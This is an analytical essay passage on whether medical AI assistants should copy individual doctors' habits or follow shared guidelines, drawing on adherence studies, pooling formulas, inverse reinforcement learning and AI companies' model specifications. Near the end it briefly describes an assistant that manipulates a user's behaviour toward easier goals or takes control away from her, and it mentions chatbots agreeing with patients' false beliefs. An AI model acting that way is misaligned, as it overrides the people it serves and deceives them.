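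The studies also measure mostly omissions. McGlynn and colleagues found problems more often on their underuse indicators (46.3%) than on their overuse indicators (11.3%). But 92% of the indicators in the list for children's care concerned underuse, which leaves little chance of detecting overuse. Dr A's unnecessary antibiotics would lower her score only if an indicator covered them.

Reviewers can allow for a good reason to withhold treatment only if the doctor recorded it, because they can't tell an unrecorded refusal from an oversight. Runciman and colleagues excluded patients with known allergies and similar obstacles. Hibbert and colleagues went further and counted a recommendation as followed if the resident had refused the care or the record showed a justifiable departure, but adherence was still only 53.2%.

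Such reasons can account for much of an apparent shortfall. In *Adherence to European Society of Cardiology guidelines at discharge*, a study of 428 heart patients in Georgia, 74.5% left the hospital with all five recommended types of drug. Another 15.2% had a documented contraindication or intolerance, which explains about three-fifths of the cases where patients left without all five.

A doctor can also depart from a guideline and still treat the patient well. In *CareTrack*, a letter about the Australian study, Mackay (2012) imagines a patient whose blood pressure has been excellent for 15 years on a beta-blocker, with no side effects. Under the study's criteria, his care would apparently count as inappropriate, but switching him to a recommended drug that made him cough would count as appropriate. McGlynn and colleagues chose to measure clinicians' actions because clinicians control these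 most directly, and because patients' results depend on how sick they were at the start. Those are fair reasons for judging doctors this way, but Mackay's patient would still be better off if his AI assistant left his treatment alone.

The newest measurement avoids some of these problems by using written cases, in which the patient cannot refuse treatment and the doctor knows only what the description says about the patient. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave nine primary care doctors 200 patient descriptions, with one doctor per case. They compared the doctors' plans with BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that turns current evidence into recommendations.

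An AI grader accepted reasonable alternatives, such as an equivalent drug, but rated only 50.5% of the doctors' plans fully acceptable. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist care, which partly explains the low score. On ordinary clinic cases, the doctors reached 61%. Their plans mostly fell short by leaving things out, and only 2% contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose. Since doctors write briefly and often spread tests over several visits, the score probably overstates how much care real patients would miss.

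### One assistant for thousands of doctors

After submitting each plan, the doctors saw an AI model's recommendation and could revise the plan. The share of fully acceptable plans rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. About a quarter of the plans moved up at least one grade, and 3% moved down. No control group took a second look without AI, so extra time may explain some of the gain. The grading also favored thorough plans.

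The gain is still large enough to explain why supporters of a common standard find AI attractive. *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare* puts adherence to guidelines in the United States, England and Australia at around 60%, despite decades of effort to improve care. Training has to reach doctors one at a time, as does the feedback on their own practice that Runciman and colleagues cite as a promising remedy. But a developer can update one assistant and change the advice that thousands of doctors receive the next day.

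An assistant with the same reach can also spread a mistake. In the dose example, a single assistant removes the noise but gives everyone the assistant's bias. It also removes the disagreement that might have exposed the error. If doctors in Stowe and Waterbury had all followed one assistant with Stowe's habits, Wennberg would have had no difference to notice.

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested the effect of an outdated standard. They wrote 630 cases for which the recommendations had recently changed, and gave seven models the new edition of the relevant guidance, the old edition or neither. The new edition raised adherence by 15 points on average. With the old edition, every model did worse than it had with no guidance. Recommendations also differ between countries. Without guidance, the models scored 11.1 points higher on cases judged by American recommendations than on matching cases judged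 by international ones. A single assistant could therefore spread American practice to places where experts advise something else.

Models that so readily follow the text they are given might also follow a doctor's past cases if they retrieved those instead. Supporters of a common standard can argue that a mistake in a shared guideline is easier to fix than a bad habit, because whoever finds the mistake can correct it for everyone, while the habit may be stored in thousands of separate profiles.

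Someone has to keep correcting the common standard, though. Of the 354 American topics in the BMJ collection, 140 changed in clinically important ways between December 2025 and September 2026, so an assistant that nobody updated would soon be enforcing outdated advice.

### The charge of "cookbook medicine"

Critics of guidelines call them "cookbook medicine" because they seem to make doctors follow recipes regardless of the patient. Supporters reply that a good standard allows for exceptions. One of Runciman's indicators, for example, checks that doctors do not give the blood thinner warfarin to patients with an irregular heartbeat who are actively bleeding. *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline* uses the word "adherence" rather than "compliance" because "adherence" better conveys that doctors may have legitimate reasons to depart from a recommendation.

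A doctor who makes an exception can give her reason, and a colleague can check it. If Dr A prescribes an antibiotic for a cold only because she usually does, she has no medical reason for a colleague to check. Many doctors recognize that habit affects their own practice. In *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, a survey of 260 Dutch general practitioners, 94% believed that their national guidelines rested on sound and sufficient evidence, yet 35% said they had difficulty changing their routines and habits to follow them, so at least 29% said both. An assistant that copied these doctors' habits would work against a standard they accept.

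An assistant could instead suggest the standard treatment, let the doctor override it, and ask for her reason when she does. Dr B could then record the facts that make antibiotics right for her patients, which would distinguish her from Dr A. The reasons doctors give may not reveal much, as with the kidney disease alert in the previous section, and a doctor in a hurry may pick whatever answer closes the window.

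Kahneman accepts that people will resist a system that leaves them nothing to think about. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, created under a 1984 law, until the guidelines became advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then returned to roughly their earlier level, and the judges were happier. Kahneman's solution is to keep professional judgment but delay it, so that people assess each aspect of a case separately before forming an overall view. An assistant could ask Dr A about her patient's fever, breathing and chest sounds before either of them proposes a treatment. If she then departed from the guideline, she would at least have considered this patient first.

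## Mixed designs: adapt the manner, pool the records, or learn from the best

An assistant could combine personalization with a common standard in several ways. It could adapt how it works with each doctor while giving all of them the same medical advice. It could blend a doctor's record with her colleagues' records and rely more on hers as it grows. Or it could learn from the doctors whose patients do best and offer their practice to everyone.

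### Adapting the manner but not the content

Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, argue that AI should standardize the evidence-based steps and adapt to each doctor's workflow and preferred way of communicating. They oppose mirroring each doctor's way of interpreting scans because it "would encode inter-reader variability as a feature," when disagreement between readers is a known problem with the quality of diagnosis. Dr A's assistant could then learn how much explanation she wants and when not to interrupt her, but it would give her the same advice about colds as it gives other doctors.

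They also suggest building "physician-specific models of reasoning" from signals such as cursor movements, gaze and edits to reports, which is hard to reconcile with this warning. Their examples include two systems for outlining tumors on scans, developed by some of the same researchers. Clinical-SAM learns a doctor's personal standard for an acceptable outline from whether she accepts or rejects each one. LORE stores her corrections and applies them to later cases. Both save her from making the same correction repeatedly, but deciding where a tumor ends is a clinical judgment. If she habitually draws the edge too tight, LORE will repeat her error on the next patient. Her corrections alone do not show whether she fixed a software mistake or introduced an error.

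Radiotherapy researchers use the word "style" for choices like this. Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *PSA-Net*, studied the area that doctors mark for radiation after surgeons have removed a cancerous prostate. With no visible tumor left, the doctor has to outline the region where cancer cells may remain. Four specialists at one Texas hospital worked from the same guideline, yet a neural network given the scan and the outline correctly identified the responsible doctor 87% of the time. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) then simulated how each doctor would have treated the same patients. Nearby organs received different doses depending on the doctor's style, but every important measure except the maximum dose at a single point stayed within acceptable limits.

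Before building a system that copied these styles, Balagopal and colleagues checked whether they affected patients. Among 199 patients followed for a median of 4.3 years, they found no significant difference between the doctors in cancer recurrence or severe side effects. The check was sensible, but the study was too small to rule out important differences. Blood tests suggested a recurrence in only 37 patients. Five patients had severe bowel complications, and four of them had the same doctor. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and would give every experienced doctor's judgment equal weight until someone proves that one is worse.

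### How firmly to state a finding

Manner is just as hard to separate from content in a written report. Li and colleagues, who taught their system the conventions that radiologists share, treat the language of uncertainty as part of style, along with tone and structure. But "possible pneumonia" and "likely pneumonia" also express different probabilities of pneumonia, which can be right or wrong.

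In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases on 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. Each pair had a report on a chest X-ray and one on a matching CT scan, which shows more detail and which the researchers treated as the truth. They used a survey of radiologists to estimate the probability each phrase conveys. If a radiologist's wording is well calibrated, a condition she describes as 30% likely will be present in 30% of such patients.

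The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident when they used words like "likely." Their habits also differed, with one often writing "may" and another preferring "likely." An assistant that learned each radiologist's word choices would also copy her miscalibration. Wang and colleagues instead calculated which substitutions would make the wording more accurate. For fluid in the lungs, for example, they suggested replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may." The substitutions reduced the error on reports set aside for testing, but nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would adopt them.

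*The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes an honest expression of uncertainty from hedging, "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment." Radiologists sometimes hedge to protect themselves from lawsuits, although there is evidence that this does not work. Hedging and honest uncertainty can produce the same wording, so an assistant trained on past reports would learn both.

How firmly a report is worded can also change the patient's care. In one case from Tie and colleagues, a physician wrote that a slightly enlarged lump in a patient's neck was possibly a metastasis and recommended a biopsy. Their model's draft listed inflammation from earlier treatment as the more likely cause and recommended only a follow-up check. A reviewing physician marked the draft down for being too definite.

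In another example, Tie and colleagues generated two drafts for the same lung cancer patient, changing only the code for the physician's identity. One draft recommended a dedicated CT or MRI scan for a nodule on the patient's left adrenal gland, while the other said the nodule could be monitored on future routine scans. The physician who originally read the scan had called the nodule most likely benign and had not recommended any test for it. A single example cannot show that the code captured a real habit of either physician, but radiologists do differ greatly in how likely they are to recommend follow-up. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations* cites an analysis that found a nearly sevenfold difference between radiologists after adjustment for the patient and the type of exam.

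A developer can try to protect the content by settling it before applying any style. Li and colleagues describe a system by Yan and co-authors in which one model extracts the clinical findings as a structured list, and a language model then writes them up in a particular radiologist's style, using a few of her reports as examples. Human judges could not distinguish the results from real reports in more than 75% of cases. This design also makes errors easier to find, because a developer can turn the finished report back into a list and compare it with the original. But the list would have to include how probable each finding is and what the doctor should do next. Otherwise the language model has to fill those in, and it may take them from the radiologist's old reports.

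The best test of whether something is a matter of manner is whether changing it could affect the patient's care. Changing the layout of a note usually won't, but moving the edge of a radiation field could. Even shortening a note can affect care if it leaves out a finding that another doctor needs.

### Pooling a user's record with the group's

A new user's record is too short to show what she usually does. Partial pooling deals with this by estimating her pattern as a weighted average of her own record and the group's:

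estimate = *w* × (her own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the group's rate),

where

*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*).

Here *t*² is the variance between users, which measures how much doctors' long-run rates differ. The variance per case, *s*², measures how much a doctor's individual decisions vary around her long-run rate, and *n* is the number of her cases the assistant has seen.

The formula weights her own average and the group's average in inverse proportion to the variance of each one's error. Her own average can differ from her long-run rate by chance, and the variance of this error is *s*²/*n*, which shrinks as cases accumulate. The group's average differs from her rate because she is not the average doctor, and the variance of that error is *t*², however many cases she has.

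Suppose that prescribing rates for colds in Dr A's region have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so *t* = 0.15. If she prescribes for 70% of her patients, *s*² for this yes-or-no decision is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table shows the assistant's estimate of her rate if she keeps to exactly 70% throughout.

| Colds seen | Weight on her own record | Estimate of her rate | Distance from the warranted 5% |
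|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 25 points |
| 10 | 0.52 | 51% | 46 points |
| 100 | 0.91 | 67% | 62 points |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 70% | 65 points |

Pooling reduces chance error. A doctor whose long-run rate is 30% has about a 15% chance of prescribing for five or more of her first ten patients with colds. If she prescribes for exactly five, her own record gives an estimate of 50%, while the pooled estimate is about 40%. After ten cases each, the typical error across all doctors is about 10 percentage points with pooling, compared with 14 for a doctor's own record alone and 15 for the group average alone.

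But Dr A overprescribes consistently, and pooling does not correct this once the assistant has enough of her data. The assistant's rate is closest to the warranted rate before it has seen any of her patients. Even then its rate is 25 points too high, because her colleagues overprescribe too.

Pooling can even make things worse for a doctor who was right. Suppose Dr C gives an antibiotic to one of her first 20 patients with colds, which is the warranted rate. The same formula puts a weight of 0.68 on her record and estimates her rate at 13%, because the remaining weight goes to her colleagues' rate, which is too high.

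A developer could replace the regional average with the warranted rate of 5%. With the same weights, the estimate for Dr A after ten colds would fall from 51% to 39%, but after 1,000 colds it would still be 69%. The guideline would keep its influence only if the developer capped the weight of her record. The developer would have to set that cap by deciding how far to trust her, because the formula is designed to predict what she does.

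The weight also depends on how much doctors differ. With ten cases, Dr A's own record would get a weight of 0.11 if the standard deviation between doctors were 5 points, and 0.81 if it were 30 points. The assistant would therefore defer to her soonest on the decisions where doctors disagree most, even if the disagreement is unwarranted.

The radiotherapy study shows both the strength of pooling and this weakness. Balagopal and colleagues built a network with a shared part that learned from all four doctors' patients and a separate part for each doctor. They scored each model's outlines from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with the doctor's own. Models trained on one doctor's patients alone scored between 76 and 83, and a fully pooled model scored between 82 and 88. The combined design scored between 85 and 89 and did best for all four doctors. But it beat the pooled model by only 0.2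 points for one doctor, who had the fewest patients in the comparison of outcomes. This fits the idea that individual tuning needs data.

However, like the scores for Dr A's assistant, these scores measure only agreement with the doctor. The Texas model's score fell to about 70 when the researchers tried it on patients from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, then rose to about 88 after they adapted it to one Mayo doctor. Both hospitals used the same guideline, yet outlines acceptable in Texas were not acceptable at Mayo. The scores don't measure which hospital's outlines were better for patients.

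Rahmim and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for their physician-specific models. When the system has too little data about a doctor on a given task, it should use a shared model, then shift openly toward her own model as data accumulate. This suits tasks where her preference is the right answer, such as how much explanation to give. But if the task is to find the edge of a tumor, more data about her will also lead the model to reproduce more of her consistent errors.

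### Learning from doctors with better results

To correct a steady error, the assistant needs information about which decisions were good, and patients' outcomes seem an obvious source. Balagopal and colleagues suggested that if one doctor's patients clearly did better, experts could use that doctor's outlines to improve the guideline.

In 2018, researchers used records from an academic hospital to test whether software learns better medicine from better doctors. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. They then trained systems to suggest orders, using the records of three groups of patients: 1,046 treated by low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 treated by high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 treated by clinicians of all kinds. They matched the groups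 to make the patients comparable.

The researchers checked the suggestions against clinical guidelines for six common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia and chest pain, and against what clinicians had ordered for patients who did better than expected. Their score is the chance that a system ranks an order that is in the reference above one that isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

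| Source of the suggestions | Agreement with guidelines, range across diagnoses | Agreement with orders in better-than-expected cases, mean |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's own order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The system that learned from all clinicians did better than the one that learned only from the low-mortality clinicians. This does not mean that the low-mortality clinicians practiced worse medicine, since the system trained on everyone had five times as many patients to learn from. The researchers describe the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Selecting the best clinicians may remove some bad habits, but it leaves less data and makes the patterns noisier. The researchers did not test whether patients fared better when clinicians followed one system's suggestions instead of another's.

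The best clinicians are also hard to identify. If 1,000 equally skilled doctors each treated 100 hospital patients, and every patient had a 5% risk of death, about 37 of the doctors would lose at most one patient and about 28 would lose ten or more, by luck alone. An assistant that learned from the first group would be copying doctors who were no more skilled than the rest.

Partial pooling is useful here because it shows how little we can learn about a doctor from a short record of deaths. If doctors' true death rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the variance per patient is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. After 100 patients, a doctor's own death rate should therefore get a weight of only about 0.17, and the weight reaches one half only after 475 patients. Hospital patients also see several clinicians, which makes it even harder to credit a good result to one of them.

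Which doctors an AI learns from may matter less when many of them already order the same things. A companion study, *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018), compared a university teaching service, where trainees help provide care, with a service staffed only by fully trained doctors. The order patterns differed somewhat, but the top suggestions from both were similar and agreed with guidelines. These patterns were averages over whole services, so they would barely reflect the habits of one doctor like Dr A.

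Errors that most doctors share would remain. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of a medical community that prescribes statins based only on cholesterol levels. A system that imitates these doctors will do the same, regardless of whether their patients go on to have heart trouble. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) treats the pooled pattern as a baseline that any more elaborate system should beat. It recommends comparing a learned treatment policy with what doctors actually did, with giving everyone the same treatment, and with a model of the doctors' combined choices. If that last model does best, the result may reflect a "clinical wisdom of the crowds."

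Majority voting is not always the best way to combine experts' judgments either. Researchers who trained models on expert labels from acute care found that majority votes consistently led to worse models, though there may not always be a "super expert" to learn from instead. In most cases, the best models came from a consensus among only the experts whose labels followed a learnable pattern. This selection removes erratic judgments, but it would not remove Dr A's, because her steady habit is easy to learn.

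Even if developers could identify the best doctors, they would not know which of their decisions to copy. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) examines this problem in patients who may be developing septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Existing methods rank a patient's whole course of treatment and apply that rank to every decision in it. But most decisions are routine, and any reasonable choice would have led to a similar result. An unnecessary treatment at a routine moment therefore gets as much credit as the decision that kept the patient out of shock. According to the paper, no existing quality-weighting method identifies the decisions on which expert and non-expert clinicians differ.

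Learning from the best may be easier in jobs where results are quick and easy to count. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant for customer support agents. Agents using it resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled barely changed. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the assistant had spread the better agents' practices to the others. Recovery rates would be a poorer guide to Dr A, because most of her patients get better with or without the drug. A ranking by recovery could easily place her among the best.

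Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a later version of the support-agent study, which found that top agents followed the AI's recommendations more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. The researchers warn that if the most skilled people contribute fewer original solutions, future versions of the AI may be worse at solving new problems. A hospital that trained an assistant on its best doctors could face this problem at the first update, because those doctors' recent records would already contain the assistant's own suggestions.

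## What a habit shows about what the user wants, and whose wishes count

An assistant that follows a doctor's record treats what she did as a guide to what she wants. Economists call this idea revealed preference, and it often works well enough, since someone who buys tea every morning probably likes tea. But people also forget things, misjudge odds and act out of routine, so their behavior reflects both their aims and their errors. Those who would let an assistant follow Dr A and those who would hold her to a guideline disagree about how to interpret such behavior and about how much her wishes should count when someone else takes the drug.

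### Why a record cannot separate goals from mistakes

AI researchers study the first problem as inverse reinforcement learning. A program uses a person's actions to estimate her reward function, a score for how much she values each action in each situation. Most such programs model her as acting optimally apart from random slips, so they treat a consistent error as a preference. If Dr A prescribes antibiotics for 70% of colds, for example, such a program will infer that she values prescribing them.

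Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could infer without that assumption. They split a person into two hidden parts. The reward function *R* holds her goals. The planner *p* is whatever turns those goals into actions, including her skill, her biases and her false beliefs. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

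*p*(*R*) = π.

The program observes the user's behavior, π, and has to infer her goals, *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. It still cannot recover her goals, because for any goals there is some planner that turns them into the same behavior. A planner that ignores the goals and always produces π is enough to prove this. The problem is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

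Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that a program that guesses the user's goals can do very badly. Whatever the program does, its shortfall under some possible goals is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any goals.

Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The main result of the paper is that this does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. By this measure, three absurd accounts of Dr A are about as simple as any account that fits her record:

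- She has no goals and just behaves as she does.
- She values exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action she values most.
- She dislikes exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action she values least.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behavior, which every explanation has to contain anyway. For any sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which her goals are reversed and she chooses actions that work against them. Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot help us distinguish a doctor who wants her patients to get well from one who wants them to stay ill but keeps failing.

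The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true account is more complex than the absurd ones. They reason that a realistic description of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

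People nevertheless judge one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Most people would assume that Dr A does not want to harm her patients, although her orders don't prove it. A developer who trains an assistant on those orders also makes such an assumption. If the assistant simply repeats what Dr A did, the developer has in effect chosen the second absurd account, in which she never makes a mistake.

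### Two readings of Dr A

Consider one of the 65 patients to whom Dr A gives an antibiotic he does not need. Suppose that the drug is worth 10 units to a patient with a bacterial infection, and that it costs 1 unit in side effects and antibiotic resistance whether he has one or not. Dr A prescribes it when

10*q* + *v* − 1 > 0,

where *q* is the chance she gives to a bacterial infection and *v* is the value she places on reassuring him with a prescription. The true chance is 2%.

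She may judge the chance of infection correctly and care a lot about reassurance, with *v* = 1.3. The sum is then 0.2 + 1.3 − 1 = 0.5, so she prescribes. Or she may place no value on reassurance and overestimate the chance of infection at 15%, which gives 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. She prescribes by the same margin in both cases, so the assistant could not tell them apart even if it could measure how strongly she favored prescribing. She may also have stopped weighing these factors years ago and now prescribe out of routine.

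Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better than hers. These opposite goals lead to the same move. An observer could tell them apart by reading Alice's reasoning directly or, more practically, by watching her play when she knew what Bob held.

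The same approach works for Dr A if one of the factors she might be responding to changes. Suppose a quick test could rule out a bacterial infection, and some patients feel reassured after a conversation and say they would rather not take a drug.

| Explanation of Dr A's habit | Ordinary cold | Test rules out bacteria | Patient already reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values reassuring patients | Prescribes | Prescribes | Does not prescribe |
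| She overrates bacterial infection | Prescribes | Does not prescribe | Prescribes |
| She acts out of routine | Prescribes | Prescribes | Prescribes |

An assistant could look for the two unusual kinds of case if her record contains enough of them. But the table works only if she believes the test. If she distrusts it, she may still overestimate the chance of infection after a negative result and keep prescribing, which will make her look like a doctor who acts out of routine. Each new observation helps only if the assistant also assumes something about what she believed at the time.

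The assistant could also ask her. She might say "He was worried and I wanted to give him something" or "it sounded bacterial", which suggest different explanations. Such answers are easy to collect and useful, but they can mislead. Most doctors who overrode the kidney disease alert described earlier gave a reason that revealed little about their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they are partly unaware of their own biases.

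Her reaction to information may reveal more. If she learns that about 5% of her patients with colds need an antibiotic and then prescribes far fewer, she was probably mistaken about the risk. Physicians in Morrisville similarly cut their tonsillectomies after seeing Wennberg's data. They changed so readily that their earlier rate seems unlikely to have reflected a considered preference for surgery. However, some may have changed because they were embarrassed in front of their colleagues, which would produce the same drop in the rate.

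A third source of evidence is what Dr A chooses when she has time to think. An assistant could ask her, on a quiet afternoon, what she would like it to suggest for colds in general. Like the Dutch general practitioners who had trouble changing their routines, she might well choose a rule that differs from her record. But with no patient in front of her, she may overlook something she would notice in the clinic. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments for one side. Dr A's answer may therefore depend partly on how the assistant presents the question.

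Each explanation calls for different help. If Dr A overestimates how common infection is, the assistant can show her how rare it is. If she wants to reassure her patients, it can draft a page on how long colds last and when to come back. If she prescribes out of routine, she may need only a question that makes her stop and consider the case. Writing the antibiotic order for her would match her record best, but it is poor help in all three cases.

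### What doctors believe and what patients want

A more charitable explanation is that Dr A's patients may want antibiotics, and some may have chosen her because she prescribes them. Her record would then reflect her patients' preferences as well as her own, and an assistant that copied it would serve both her and her patients.

Economists have tested a version of this explanation on Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts average spending per patient at under $7,000 in some regions and nearly $14,000 in others, after adjustment for local prices. Differences in illness and income could not explain the gap. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) examined whether patients' demands or doctors' decisions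 explained it.

The researchers surveyed patients and doctors about hypothetical cases. Patients said, for example, whether they would want a test that their doctor considered unnecessary, and how they would want to be treated near the end of life. Doctors said how they would treat patients such as an elderly man with advanced heart failure. The researchers called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive treatment than guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they favored relieving the symptoms of severely ill patients. They then compared the answers from each region with Medicare spending there.

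Patient demand was relatively unimportant in explaining variation in medical practice. The way doctors' practices were organized mattered more, and doctors' beliefs about treatment mattered most. Cutler and colleagues estimate that beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence are associated with 35% of Medicare spending on end-of-life care, 12% of spending on heart attack patients, and 12% of spending on all enrollees.

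The design deals with two of the difficulties above. As in a noise audit, every doctor read the same description, so private information can't explain the differences in their answers. The researchers also judged the answers against guidelines, which gave them a standard outside the doctors' behavior. Relying on the guidelines is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. If the guidelines were wrong about some of these patients, some of the beliefs the researchers counted as unsupported might be correct.

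Patients' wishes may still matter to their own care. Preferences can differ greatly between neighbors yet average out to much the same in every region, and then they could not explain why one region spends twice as much as another. Some of Dr A's patients, for example, may care a great deal about getting an antibiotic. The study also links beliefs with spending but doesn't prove that one causes the other, and what people say about an imagined illness may differ from what they choose when they have it. Still, the study weakens the charitable explanation. When a region's doctors treat patients unusually intensively, their patients' wishes are probably not the main reason.

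Even a patient's own choices can be a poor guide to what he wants if he did not understand his options. Patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites, are meant to help with this. They explain the decision, set out the evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and help the patient decide which of these matter most to him. Developers design them mainly for preference-sensitive care.

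*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the international research organization Cochrane, combined 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
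| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |

The first row is the most relevant here. If 40 in 100 patients made an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, about 70 in 100 would do so with a decision aid. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in this result, compared with high confidence in the other three, and only about a tenth of the trials contributed to it. Cochrane accepts in its summary, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, that further research could strengthen this evidence. Decision aids did not reduce people's regret about their decisions. Consultations in which clinicians used them took about a minute and a half longer.

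These trials tested how thousands of patients reacted to information. Under usual care, many people chose something that did not fit what they valued, or knew too little to tell whether it did. An assistant trained on the past choices of a urologist's patients would learn from those choices too. It would do better to give the next patient the information and ask him what he wants. A chatbot could do much of this if it did not simply agree with patients' false beliefs, a weakness researchers have tested for.

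### When the cost falls on someone else

A man uses an AI assistant to order his dinner, and on most nights he has chosen fried food. He may enjoy it and accept the risk to his health, or he may mean to eat better and give in when he is tired. His order history fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann point out, in criticizing revealed preference, that a person who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

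The assistant can still reasonably offer him the fried food, perhaps after asking once whether he wants to change anything. If this is a mistake, he is the one harmed, and he can give the assistant a new instruction at any time. If the assistant instead decided that he secretly wanted salad, it would be making a choice that belongs to him.

Dr A's habit is different because it puts other people at risk. Her patients risk the side effects of the antibiotics, and other people are also harmed if bacteria become resistant. Her patients never see the assistant's suggestion, so they cannot correct it. Even if she sincerely prefers to reassure people with antibiotics, that preference does not justify the prescription the way the man's enjoyment justifies his dinner. So when an assistant cannot tell whether a clinical habit is a preference or an error, it has less reason to follow the habit than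 it would for one like the man's.

The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. The man may also be ordering for his children. A patient who wants an antibiotic for his cold can accept the side effects for himself, but he can't consent to the risk of resistance on everyone else's behalf.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn of the risks of having an assistant find out what people really want and act on it. If a person is bad at pursuing her goals, a program that tries to satisfy them can do better by taking control away from her. It may even gain by changing her behavior to fit goals that are easier to satisfy. They compare this with an advertiser who manipulates people into buying a product and concludes from the sales that they really like it. An assistant could make the same mistake if it suggested antibiotics and then treated each order Dr A accepted as proof of what she wanted.

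### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have each published a long document on how their models should weigh a user's request against her deeper aims and the interests of others. OpenAI released the current edition of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as specific instructions.

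The Spec describes two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, will fail people in cases they did not foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment," according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI therefore asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. Similar evidence could distinguish between the two readings of Dr A. The model may raise such points, for example when a user is about to send an angry email she might regret, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarizes the position as warning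 people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

Under a new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should use memories and past conversations to understand a person's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, it should not overgeneralize from them or let them override the details of the current request. In an earlier edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that personalization in its own products would never override any principle ranked above a "guideline," the weakest kind of default. Under rules like these, Dr A's history of often prescribing antibiotics would be a clue to what she might want, but would give the model no reason to be less accurate about colds.

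The Spec covers people outside the conversation mainly under two of its five core values. Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Acting with care includes paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected and respecting professional norms. Both values would count against drafting a needless prescription without comment.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) similarly distinguishes what a user immediately asks for from the final goal behind it. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only himself, Claude should generally favor his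 autonomy.

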